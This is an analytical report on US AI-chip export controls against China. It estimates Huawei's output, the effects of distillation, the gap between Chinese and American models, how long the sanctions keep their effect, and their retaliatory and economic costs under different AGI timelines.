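Memory is by far the larger problem in 2026, but by 2028 weak processors matter almost as much. As CXMT grows, a sanction on memory becomes less effective, and the older sanction on EUV machines, which keeps Huawei's processors weak, accounts for more of the gap.

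Even implausibly large-scale smuggling would not close Huawei's gap with Nvidia. If Huawei smuggled in ten times as much high-bandwidth memory in 2028 as China could supply, its output would rise to about 11 million H100-equivalents, 11 percent of Nvidia's. The memory would cost more than $40 billion.

The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) reached a similar result with more generous assumptions. It assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027, and still estimated that Huawei would produce 5, 4 and then 2 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia. But Nvidia's output differs from America's, because Nvidia sells to the whole world and Google and others design their own chips. The comparison therefore shows how slowly China can replace imports, but not how far the country as a whole is behind.

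### Reasons to expect a faster catch-up

On September 17, 2026, Huawei moved the launch of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, from late 2027 to the first quarter of that year, as The Straits Times' *Huawei speeds up launch of new AI chip to take on Nvidia* reports. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs* lists the chip's speed as 4 petaflops (millions of billions of calculations a second) on the 4-bit numbers that suit running models, compared with 2 for the Ascend 950 and 35 for Nvidia's Rubin. The earlier launch cuts Nvidia's advantage per chip in 2027 from about 17.5 times to about 9.

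Huawei's newer 960DT chip does much less to raise total computing output while memory is scarce. It has 288 gigabytes of fast memory, and the smaller version of the older 950DT has 96. The memory in one 960DT could therefore supply three of the smaller 950DTs, which together do 50 percent more arithmetic than the 960DT.

Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips so that all of them can exchange data at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix links 384, and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 systems of linked 910C chips are in use. Huawei has announced systems of 8,192 chips and, later, clusters of up to 100,000. In systems that large, data for a distant chip has to pass through several shared connections, which can become congested. Whether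 the chips work well together then depends on the software and the task. By July, the only Atlas 950 system Huawei had shown in public had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the advertised maximum of 8,192.

Nvidia's Jensen Huang has asked why China can't simply connect four or ten times as many chips, since its energy is cheap. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* replies that China has too few AI chips to do this, and that its developers would have to concentrate the chips they have more than any American company does. Cheap electricity does help Huawei run inefficient chips. According to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, Nvidia's latest chips do about 2.5 times as much computing per unit of energy as Huawei's. But extra power is useless without chips and memory, as Qian points out in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*.

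DeepSeek's plans show both China's progress in making AI chips and its shortage of them. The company intends to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips at a data center in Inner Mongolia to run its models. That is half the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026, but it is equal to only about 81,000 H100s. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the same figure for Huawei's separate large data center in that region, which has 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest. Huawei admits that it can't make enough chips to meet Chinese demand, and recently raised the price of the 950DT by 60 percent.

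Some forecasters expect more Chinese memory than Epoch AI's 2028 estimate implies. *Escape Velocity*, by the American consultancy Futurum, puts China's HBM one generation behind instead of two and expects independence in memory by 2027 or 2028. Its main evidence is that CXMT's quarterly revenue grew about 20-fold between early 2023 and late 2025. But most of that revenue came from ordinary memory, which is much easier to make than HBM. Heffernan reports that CXMT has started making HBM3E, a recent type of HBM, but only on a small scale.

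Epoch AI also worked through an optimistic case for 2030, in which China starts 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei would then make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is at most 18 percent of what Nvidia should make in 2028, but three to four times the computing power China has today from all sources. With that much new supply each year, China could do a great deal with AI, even if the United States had far more.

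China is progressing more slowly in lithography. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment announced a machine for the older 28-nanometer generation in 2023, but according to Heffernan, no factory has put it to use. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype EUV machine that produced the required light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted working chips by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines to be ready for production until after 2030.

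Until then, Huawei hopes to get around the problem by stacking one layer of processor on another, a technique it calls LogicFolding. It already does this in a smartphone chip, with 54 percent more transistors per square millimeter. Large AI chips are much harder to stack because both layers have to work. At the defect density in the earlier example, half of the stacks made from smartphone chips would work, but only about 1 percent of those made from 800-square-millimeter chips would. Huawei plans its first stacked Ascend for 2030, two years after Nvidia should start stacking much denser layers. Export controls don't cover most of the tools for joining two layers, but Washington and its allies could still extend the controls to them.

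### Market share and total compute

Chinese companies could supply nearly all of China's AI chips within a few years, and the country could still be very short of compute. Park's *The Great Decoupling* cites a projection by the brokerage Bernstein that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market will fall from 39 percent in 2024 to 8 percent in 2026, with Huawei at about 50 percent. Forecasts that domestic firms together will hold 86 to 90 percent are in line with this. People often take these forecasts as proof that sanctions have failed.

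Sanctions can raise domestic companies' market share without any increase in their sales, because sanctions shrink the total market. For example, if a country would buy 5 million foreign chips and 1 million domestic ones without a ban, domestic companies would have 17 percent of the market. If a ban cut foreign sales to 150,000 and domestic companies still sold 1 million, their share would rise to 87 percent, but the country would get 1.15 million chips instead of 6 million.

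Market shares also count only chips sold inside China in a given year. They leave out older chips that are still running and chips that Chinese developers rent abroad, and they may leave out smuggled ones. According to ServerNews, the Institute for Progress forecast that American-designed chips would supply about 65 percent of the computing power available to China in 2027, though it made that forecast before the new restrictions on renting. Beijing is also keeping out H200s that Washington has licensed, which raises Huawei's market share without adding to China's supply of chips.

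### Doing more with less compute

After DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, many people concluded that clever methods could make chip sanctions pointless. Epoch AI estimates that training R1 took about a tenth as much computation as training a comparable OpenAI model, although the figure for OpenAI is a guess.

The usual reply is that American developers can use the same methods. If they have ten times as many chips as Chinese developers, and both learn to train a given model with half the compute, the American advantage is still tenfold. Better methods narrow the gap only if they help Chinese developers more than American ones.

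That reply is right about the ratio, but it overlooks what happens to the delay in months. Suppose compute grows by a factor *g* each year and better methods multiply what each chip achieves by a factor *a*. A country whose rival has R times its compute will reach the rival's present level after

ln(R) / ln(g × a) years.

A country with a tenth of its rival's chips needs 30 months to reach the rival's current capability if only its chip stock grows, by a factor of 2.5 a year (g = 2.5). It needs 14 months if better methods also triple the value of each chip every year. Shared efficiency gains therefore erode a sanction meant to keep a country from reaching a certain capability first, but they don't help the country with fewer chips if the aim is to run the most AI workers.

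Chinese developers may not gain more from efficiency than American ones. Scarcity does give them a strong reason to economize, and DeepSeek has invented important techniques. The Next Web's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* describes this leaner approach as a real difference between the two industries. But testing new methods takes a lot of compute, and some methods, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, save more compute at larger scale. American companies can also read what DeepSeek publishes, and they pay young researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living.

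Copying is faster than inventing. A small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several companies matched OpenAI's first reasoning model in a similar time. But imitators still have to find out which ideas work and train their own models, while the leader keeps improving. Epoch AI notes that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu still use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not eliminated their need for research compute.

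### Learning from American models

Distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers, is the one method that clearly favors the follower. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, a reprint from The Economist, describes an experiment in which training on 800,000 examples from DeepSeek's strongest model raised a small model's score on a mathematics test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. American developers at the frontier have no stronger model to learn from. They spend more than half their compute on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and learns from its successes.

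Anthropic reported in September 2026 that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* presents the best estimate, from the Institute for Progress, of how much Chinese developers gain from distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The leading American developers have about 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, which on past trends should put them about 13 months ahead. Distillation cuts that lead by about 6.5 months. The evidence for that number is thin and comes partly from DeepSeek's own experiments, but Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

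Distillation has limits even when nobody tries to stop it, and smaller models absorb less. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into a model with 32 billion parameters (the internal numbers a model learns), it scored 72.6 percent on a hard mathematics test, close to R1's 79.8. A version with 1.5 billion scored 28.9. According to AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*, ByteDance founder Zhang Yiming banned his AI researchers from distilling other companies' models. It cites the Chinese outlet LatePost, which reports that one reason was his belief that distillation could narrow the gap but would hardly ever lead to overtaking. Chan, a Brookings researcher who testified to Congress in April, said distillation doesn't fully explain Chinese progress. Moonshot denies that distillation accounts for the performance of its Kimi K3 model.

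American companies have also begun to block distillation. Anthropic says early evidence shows that its new safeguards cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects distillers to find ways around them. Reuters reported, in the Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, that Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, missed its planned November release partly because of the crackdown on distillation. If distillation has been hiding half of the chip sanctions' effect on Chinese models, blocking it makes the existing sanctions more valuable.

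### Training on Nvidia, running on Huawei

Chinese chips can replace American ones sooner for running models than for training them. Frontier developers such as DeepSeek still train largely on Nvidia chips but use more Chinese chips to run the finished models. Generating answers depends more on how fast a chip can read its memory than on how fast it calculates, and Huawei is less far behind on memory speed. If Huawei used Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM), its 2028 output would be 3.2 percent of Nvidia's measured by memory bandwidth and 1 percent measured by computing power.

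Many current models also split their knowledge among hundreds of specialized parts and use only a few for each word. A large Huawei cluster can spread these parts over many chips, so each chip has less to hold and run. This partly makes up for the chips' individual weakness, as long as the software keeps most of the data traffic local.

Training also appears to be starting to move to Chinese chips. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 of them, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. Huawei expects many developers to begin training on its 950DT chip in 2027. But Moonshot, which rents much of its compute abroad, thinks Chinese data centers couldn't make up for losing that compute. If the new rule cut it off completely, the time between Moonshot's major models could grow from six months to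 a year or more.

### About seven months behind

The best current estimate is that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones, or about nine counting models that American companies haven't released yet. Seven months is also the average gap that Epoch AI found from 2023 to the end of 2025, when it ranged from 4 to 14 months. ChinaTalk adds two months because Anthropic and OpenAI often hold back their strongest models for a while, whereas Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly.

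In mid-2026 the performance gap between Chinese and American models looked smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence put it at a record-low 6 percent, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous 12 months, according to The Next Web. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, Axios ran the headline *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Part of the narrowing was probably an illusion. *China is having another AI moment*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times, cites an analysis by Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defense researcher, from before that summer's releases. It found that Chinese models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones.

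American companies have since pulled away again. In November, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 was 6 to 7 months behind the best American models on cybersecurity tasks. On a broad index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* suggests that the gap, measured by release dates, could reach nine months. Analysts quoted in Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* also expect the gap to widen at first, though Huawei's chips may make up part of the shortfall in 2027.

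A seven-month gap is small for a 16-fold difference in compute. This is a reasonable argument against expecting chip sanctions alone to produce a years-long lead in model quality.

### How long the sanctions keep half their effect

China still obtains a share *q* of what it would have bought without the sanction, and the sanction's half-life depends on how quickly *q* rises. The maximum delay in years is −ln(q) / ln(g), where *g* is the factor by which compute grows each year. This maximum halves when *q* rises to its square root. For example, if compute grows by a factor of 2.5 a year, the maximum delay is 18 months when *q* is 25 percent and 9 months when *q* is 50 percent.

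Chinese production alone is unlikely to raise *q* that far before 2030. Suppose that without sanctions China would buy a fifth as much computing power as Nvidia makes. That would be about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2028, and Huawei's 1 million would cover 5 percent of it. The share Huawei could cover in 2030 depends as much on Nvidia's growth as on CXMT's. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei would cover 60 to 90 percent if Nvidia's output stayed at its 2028 level, but only 15 to 23 percent if it doubled each year.

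The estimates below are judgments based on this evidence. They count from the start of 2027 and assume that Washington keeps enforcing the rules.

| Sanction on | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished and rented chips | 2 years | 5 years | 9 years |
| Chipmaking equipment | 4 years | 8 years | 13 years |

For finished and rented chips, the low estimate assumes that Chinese memory arrives on Futurum's schedule and that smugglers replace much of the rented compute. The middle estimate assumes that Chinese output covers about half the shortfall in the early 2030s. The high estimate assumes that Nvidia grows so fast that Huawei does little to catch up until it has better chipmaking machines. For equipment, the low estimate assumes that a Chinese EUV machine is in regular production by about 2030. The middle estimate allows several more years for China to make such machines in quantity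 and get good yields from them. The high estimate is close to Erich Grunewald's view that controls could still constrain China into the late 2030s or beyond.

These numbers are for compute, and a sanction's effect on model quality can fade sooner, as distillation shows. The US may also well loosen its rules before China catches up. If loosening a rule ended its whole effect at once, applying the survival rates of past US measures would cut the middle estimates to about 1.3 years for chips and 2.3 years for equipment. The real figures would be somewhat longer, because China would still lack the chips it couldn't buy for a while after a ban ended.

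Several things would change the estimates for chips. CXMT should be starting about 55,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2027. A much higher figure would support the low estimate, as would a leading Chinese model trained entirely on Ascend chips or a fall in the price of the 950DT. If Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, isn't out by the middle of 2027, the restriction on renting is probably working and smugglers aren't making up for the lost computing power. For equipment, the most important evidence would be a Chinese EUV machine that prints working chips. If that happens by 2028, the middle estimate of eight years is too long, though going from a prototype that makes a few good chips to a factory that makes millions would still take years.

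## Costs that arrive years after the sanctions

A forecast of early AGI weakens the case for a new chip sanction, because the sanction may take effect too late. The same forecast weakens the most common objection to sanctions, that they will leave China with a stronger chip industry in the 2030s. If AGI arrives in 2029, a Chinese factory that opens in 2033 can't affect which country builds it first. In much of the debate, people apply the forecast only to the benefits of sanctions or only to their long-term harms.

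Suppose that an effect counts only if it arrives before AGI, and that AGI has the same chance *p* of arriving in any given year. An effect due in *t* years then keeps a weight of

(1 − p)^t.

| Effect due after | Weight if AGI has a 30% chance each year | Weight if AGI has a 10% chance each year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| 5 years | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| 8 years | 0.06 | 0.43 |

A ban on finished chips starts to affect new models after about two years. If it also strengthens Chinese chipmakers, that effect might take eight years. With a 30 percent chance of AGI each year, the early benefit counts for more than eight times as much as an equally large harm that arrives in year eight, but with a 10 percent chance it counts for less than twice as much. Short timelines therefore reduce the expected value of the benefit less than they reduce the expected harm. This helps a ban on chipmaking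 equipment less, because its benefit takes about five years to arrive.

The cutoff at AGI makes sense if the goal is to reach AGI first or to have more compute when it arrives, but not if the goal is to have more compute in the years afterward. A supporter who counts the extra AI workers a sanction would give the United States in 2033 also has to count any extra chips China has made by then because of the sanction.

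| Cost | When it starts | When it could affect the AI race |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese limits on mineral exports | Within weeks | Within months |
| Distrust between the governments | At once | Before AGI, when an agreement would be most useful |
| A weaker Chinese stake in Taiwan's chip factories | As Chinese firms lose access to them | Any year after that |
| Lost sales for US companies | Within a quarter | Years later, through less research |
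| Foreign customers lost to Chinese suppliers | When China has chips to spare | Probably the 2030s |
| Faster Chinese self-sufficiency | Investment rises at once | Probably the 2030s |

### How a ban could build up China's chip industry

For decades, Beijing pressed Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, but they were reluctant because foreign ones were usually better. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* argues that the controls overcame this reluctance. A company that may lose its foreign supplier needs a domestic one, even if it is inferior. The domestic supplier then gains reliable customers, whose complaints help it improve.

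The article's best evidence is about chipmaking equipment. Chinese toolmakers had 10 to 15 percent of their home market before the controls tightened. Their share rose to 25 percent in 2024 and 35 percent in 2025, exceeding the government's target of 30 percent. But most of the gain was probably in equipment for older chips.

The controls also gave Chinese companies a reason to pool their engineers. According to the journal American Affairs, Huawei is at the center of a network of about 2,000 companies across the chip industry and about 30 organizations working on advanced lithography. The memory maker YMTC began removing American technology from its factories in 2019, when no significant US controls applied to it, because it feared sanctions. The project occupied more than 800 people at the company and its suppliers.

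The third part of the argument is state money. China's government started a national chip fund of 139 billion yuan in 2014, a second of 204 billion in 2019 and a third of 344 billion (about $47.5 billion) in 2024, according to *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership* (2025) from the Washington think tank ITIF. ITIF concludes that the United States is speeding up China's rise.

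### Where China would be without sanctions

The first of those funds came years before the controls, so the dates also support the other side. Gregory Allen, in CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, traces the policy to a 2006 plan that called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors. A 2015 roadmap set a goal of making EUV lithography machines in China before 2030. China also came to dominate solar cells and became a leader in electric cars without American export controls to provoke it.

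The effect of the sanctions is the difference between China's actual progress and the progress it would have made without them. Allen found that research spending by the eight largest listed Chinese toolmakers had grown very fast since 2015, but that growth slowed somewhat after 2021. If the 2022 controls had caused a boom, growth should have sped up. One possible explanation is that the later controls made Chinese firms more eager to replace foreign tools but also cut off the foreign parts and experts that had been helping them.

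This comparison may start too late. CSIS's *China’s New Strategy for Waging the Microchip Tech War* dates the decisive moment for Beijing to April 2018, when Washington cut off the Chinese telecom company ZTE. China's program began in 2014 but could have sped up in 2018, so some of the growth before 2022 may have been a reaction to earlier sanctions. Allen agrees that the ZTE case made a huge impression on Chinese leaders and that controls increased their desire for independence.

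But a government deciding on a sanction now can't undo the alarm of 2018, and a further sanction would probably add little to an effort that is already enormous. FDD's *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from a think tank that supports the controls, predicts that Beijing will accept any relaxation and go on replacing American technology anyway. Beijing blocked purchases of H20 and H200 chips that Washington was willing to license, which fits this prediction well.

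In the earlier example, the backfire is much smaller than China's loss from the sanctions. Without sanctions, China would buy about 20 million H100-equivalents in 2028. If sanctions keep out half of them, China loses about 10 million that year. Huawei is forecast to make only about 1 million using Chinese memory. Even if the sanctions caused all of that output, China would still be about 9 million short.

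The balance could change in the 2030s, once Chinese factories produce chips in large numbers. It would change fastest if Washington then lifted the sanctions, because China would have both the new factories and the foreign chips. A sanction that Washington soon drops is the worst case, because it can push Chinese companies to find other suppliers without keeping many chips from them. Allen similarly argues that half measures bring nearly all the costs of strict controls and few of the benefits.

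### What happened to Chinese firms under earlier controls

The clearest evidence that controls can speed up Chinese innovation comes from an older rule, a 2007 BIS restriction on sales to China of certain goods with both civilian and military uses. BIS had proposed to cover 77 categories but dropped 18 after a review. In *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported the restricted goods with firms that had imported only goods in the dropped categories.

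The affected firms' imports of restricted goods from the United States fell by almost 90 percent relative to the comparison group. Their research spending rose by 49 percent and their patent applications by 41 percent, and the effects grew over time. The Chinese suppliers of restricted goods more than quadrupled their patent applications in related technologies. BIS considered military importance and how easily China could buy the goods elsewhere when it chose the 18 categories, so the choice wasn't random. Patent applications are also an uncertain guide to whether a company can make a difficult product.

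*Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that being put on the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, reduced a Chinese firm's patent applications by 9.9 percent, or 14 percent after adjusting for quality. The estimate comes from matching listed firms with others that had similar patent records. The whole decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors.

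Other studies of the Entity List also disagree about whether a listing leads firms to do more research. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) found no increase in research spending at sanctioned firms between 2015 and 2022. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) cites several studies that found more research and patents after a listing. In that paper's own data for 2012 to 2024, a listing cut a firm's revenue by 58 percent and its workforce by 33 percent but didn't generally put it out of business.

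Part of the disagreement probably comes from differences between the sanctions. A listing can end a company's collaboration with Americans, while the 2007 rule only took away particular goods. But Liu's and Cao's teams both found that innovation rose further up the supply chain, which supports the backfire argument. Cao and colleagues found a modest rise in patents in the fields that supply technology to the sanctioned ones. A sanction on Huawei could therefore weaken Huawei and still help the Chinese companies that make its memory and machines.

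There is less evidence from after October 2022. Chinese applications for semiconductor patents rose by 42 percent between 2022–23 and 2023–24, compared with 9 percent for American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *China semiconductor patent applications skyrocket amid US export restrictions*. But these figures compare raw counts, with no estimate of what would have happened without the controls.

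Chen and Esposito (2026), in *The Growing Self-Reliance of Chinese Innovation*, give a reason to expect a rise anyway. They linked 6.4 million Chinese patents to scientific papers that contain the same technical phrases. Chinese science overtook American science as a source for these patents in 2021, a year before the controls. By 2025 this was also true of patents in semiconductors and AI. This is good evidence that China was becoming less dependent on American research before the controls, but it doesn't show that China can build a lithography machine.

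### Lost sales and research money

*Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, is the most detailed study of American companies. It uses the dates when BIS put Chinese companies on its restricted lists, and a database of business relationships to identify those companies' American suppliers. It compares these suppliers with other US exporters to China of similar size in the same industry, from three years before a listing to three years after.

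Suppliers stopped selling to the listed companies, as intended, but they also ended relationships with other Chinese customers, perhaps because those customers might resell the goods. Within three years, the suppliers had not found replacement customers in the United States or friendly countries. Their share prices fell 2.5 percent more than market movements would explain, costing the average supplier $857 million in market value and all suppliers together $130 billion. Their revenue, profits and employment also fell, but their investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly.

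These losses are real, but the study covers many industries and mostly concerns listings before the October 2022 chip controls. For AI chips, supporters of the controls reply that Nvidia sells all it can make. In November 2025, NVIDIA (2025) reported that chips for cloud companies were "sold out". Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that revenue for the quarter that ended in October 2026 was about twice the figure a year earlier. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that the company forecast $130 billion for the next quarter, assuming no sales of data center computing products in China. By comparison, the H20 restriction of April 2025 cost it $5.5 billion.

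This reply works only while chips are scarce. Suppose Nvidia can make 100 chips, customers outside China want 110 and Chinese customers want 20. A ban costs Nvidia almost nothing, because it sells all 100 either way, though perhaps at a slightly lower price. If demand outside China falls to 70, Nvidia loses 20 sales to the ban. Demand would probably fall that far only if AI disappointed its customers, in which case AGI would also be less likely to arrive soon. The ban therefore costs Nvidia mostly in futures where AGI takes a long time to arrive.

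Critics' larger concern is that companies with less revenue do less research, as CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* argues. So far there is no sign of this. In CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?*, Andreas Schumacher studied 30 leading chip companies. Those affected by the October 2022 controls spent 68 percent more on research in the two years afterward than in the two years before, while unaffected companies spent 27 percent more. The affected companies also gained the most from the AI boom, so they might have spent even more with Chinese sales, but these figures make a serious shortage of research money unlikely.

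Makers of chipmaking equipment have more to lose, because China is a much larger part of their business. Applied Materials earned 36 percent of its 2024 revenue there. But toolmakers' sales to China have grown so far. Caixin Global's *US House Panel Urges Tighter Curbs on Chip Equipment Exports to China* (2025) reports that the five largest sold China $38 billion worth of products and services in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022. Much of this was probably stockpiling, so their sales may fall later.

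A control that only Washington adopts can also send customers to foreign competitors. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, compared monthly trade in restricted and unrestricted products from 2017 to 2024. US controls cut American chip exports to China by 21 percent, while other countries' exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose by 66 percent, or about $11.45 billion a year, with the largest increase in the European Union. Washington can avoid much of this cost if its allies adopt matching rules at the same time.

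### Customers in other countries

Chinese suppliers could also take over markets outside China. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) points to the large number of Huawei phones and other devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. If Huawei's AI chips become nearly as good as American ones, customers there may prefer data centers that use them, because they would work smoothly with the devices those customers already have. American companies would then lose sales and the software developers who learn to work with Huawei's chips.

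For now, Huawei can't make enough chips even for its customers in China. A 2026 Asia Society commentary uses this shortage to argue against selling American chips to China, because each Nvidia chip a Chinese developer buys frees a Huawei chip for export. That is probably right while Huawei is short of memory. Later, a Chinese industry that had grown large behind sanctions could have chips to spare, which would make the Brookings argument much stronger. By the earlier production estimates, a surplus is unlikely before 2030.

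### Rare earths and other minerals

China's limits on mineral exports can do harm much sooner. In December 2024, the same month BIS restricted high-bandwidth memory, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, where manufacturers use them in chips and weapons. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) notes that many observers saw the ban as retaliation for US chip controls.

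In April 2025, after President Trump announced new tariffs, China also restricted seven rare earth elements, metals used in products such as powerful magnets. In October it announced far wider rules. These covered even foreign technology in which Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 percent of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). Few buyers could have avoided the October rules, because China refined 91 percent of the world's rare earths for magnets in 2024, according to The National's *China extends pause on rare earth export curbs for two months* (2026).

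The two governments agreed to a truce within weeks. Clark Hill's *China Hits "Pause" On Rare-Earth Export Controls* (2025) reports that Beijing suspended its October rules while Washington delayed the Affiliates Rule, which extends the Entity List to listed companies' subsidiaries. The threat to mineral supplies thus helped delay a US sanction.

As of early December 2026, the truce is still in force. China has extended its suspension of the October 2025 rules to January 10, 2027, when the wider trade truce expires, and its suspension of the ban on gallium, germanium and antimony to January 27. American buyers still have to meet China's general licensing requirements, and exports to the US military remain forbidden.

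Chip sanctions caused only part of this harm, since China's April 2025 restrictions followed tariffs. Beijing also doesn't retaliate against every new sanction. It extended the suspension of its mineral ban five days after the US rule on remote access took effect. But it can quickly restore the suspended rules. If a sanction delayed China by six months and a mineral shortage then delayed American data centers by two months, the United States would gain only four months.

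Mineral restrictions also lose their effect over time, for the same reasons that chip sanctions do. Liu and colleagues cite research on China's 2010 cuts to rare earth exports, which led to new sources of supply and new inventions in other countries. Retaliation therefore probably does the most harm in its first few years. If AGI is near, those are the years that matter, so this harm still counts almost in full.

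### China's stake in Taiwan's factories

Sanctions could also make a war over Taiwan slightly more likely by reducing what China would lose from one. TSMC's factories there make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and an attack would probably stop production. In 2019 they made Huawei's Ascend 910, so an attack then would have cut off China's own supply. According to ITIF, Huawei moved production to mainland China after US restrictions. Among the places Bonnet and colleagues studied, exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China shrank after the controls only from Taiwan and the United States.

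The danger is greatest if AGI seems close and the American lead depends on factories that China can no longer use, because stopping those factories would hurt the United States much more than China. The cost could arrive in any year, so a short timeline to AGI does little to reduce it.

China still has a stake in TSMC, because most of the foreign AI chips that its developers rent or smuggle come from there. A decision to go to war would also depend on much more than chips, including the military balance and Taiwan's politics. Any estimate of how much sanctions raise the risk of war is a guess. If they raised the yearly chance from 1 to 1.5 percent, the chance over three years would rise by about 1.5 percentage points. That increase is small, but the loss from a war would be far larger than the loss of a few months' lead in AI. Keeping some sanctions in reserve as a threat might make an attack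 less likely.

### Distrust and an agreement on AI safety

If AGI is near, there is little time to agree on how to build it safely, and sanctions may make Beijing less willing to try. Chen and Esposito warn that separating American and Chinese research gives each country fewer chances to see what the other is doing, which raises the risk that one will deploy a dangerous technology unobserved. American chip companies that do less business in China also know less about its industry, which could make an agreement to limit compute harder to check.

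Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, argues that treating AI as a race reduces international coordination to declarations of principle. Abiri criticizes the removal of safety rules in the name of competition, so the argument is only indirect evidence about chip sanctions. A government could restrict chip exports and still regulate its own AI companies strictly.

Sanctions have not stopped the United States and China from talking. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by late November and expected to meet again in December, even though Washington had just restricted remote access to chips. But much of the negotiation is over a trade truce, which first ran for a year and has been extended by only two months. An agreement on AI would need more trust than a trade truce, because each side would have to believe that the other was not secretly training a more powerful model.

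How much harm the distrust does depends on whether Beijing would otherwise have agreed to anything substantial. If it would have, a sanction that prevented the agreement could do more harm than a year's lead could offset. If Beijing would have refused anyway, the distrust has done little harm, and the lead may be the only way for American developers to gain time for safety research.

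## Calculating the value of a sanction under different AGI dates

Combining a sanction's lag, peak and half-life with the odds of different AGI dates gives the months of delay that a government can expect to have when AGI arrives. The inputs below are illustrative, and the calculation is mainly useful for finding which of them determine whether one sanction is worth more than another.

### One formula, two sanctions

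Let *T* be the number of years between the day a sanction takes effect and the arrival of AGI. *L* is the lag in years, *P* the peak delay in months and *h* the half-life in years. The delay in force when AGI arrives is

D(T) = P × 2^(−(T − L)/h) if T is at least L, and 0 if T is less than L.

The fraction (T − L)/h is the number of half-lives that have passed since the effect began. The expected value is the sum over all possible dates,

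V = Σ p(T) × D(T),

where p(T) is the probability that AGI arrives in year T.

Take a sanction on finished chips and one on chipmaking equipment, and let AGI arrive in year 2, 5 or 12:

| Sanction on | P | L | h | Delay if AGI comes in year 2 | In year 5 | In year 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 12 months | 1 year | 3 years | 9.5 months | 4.8 months | 0.9 months |
| Equipment | 24 months | 4 years | 8 years | 0 | 22 months | 12 months |

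In year 5, for example, the chip sanction is four years past its lag, or 4/3 of a half-life, which leaves 12 × 2^(−4/3) = 4.8 months.

The lags are close to the earlier estimates. The chip half-life is between the five years expected with steady enforcement and the 1.3 years expected if Washington keeps reversing its policy. The equipment half-life assumes steady enforcement, which is generous. The peaks are the least certain inputs. They happen to span the same range as the 12-to-24-month lead that Anthropic thinks possible by 2028, but Anthropic's figure refers to a lead in models.

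### Why a slow sanction survives short timelines

The next table gives the expected value for three sets of odds. "60/30/10" means a 60 percent chance of AGI in year 2, 30 percent in year 5 and 10 percent in year 12.

| Odds | Chip sanction | Equipment sanction |
|---|---|---|
| 90/8/2 | 9.0 months | 2.0 months |
| 60/30/10 | 7.2 months | 7.8 months |
| 10/30/60 | 2.9 months | 13.8 months |

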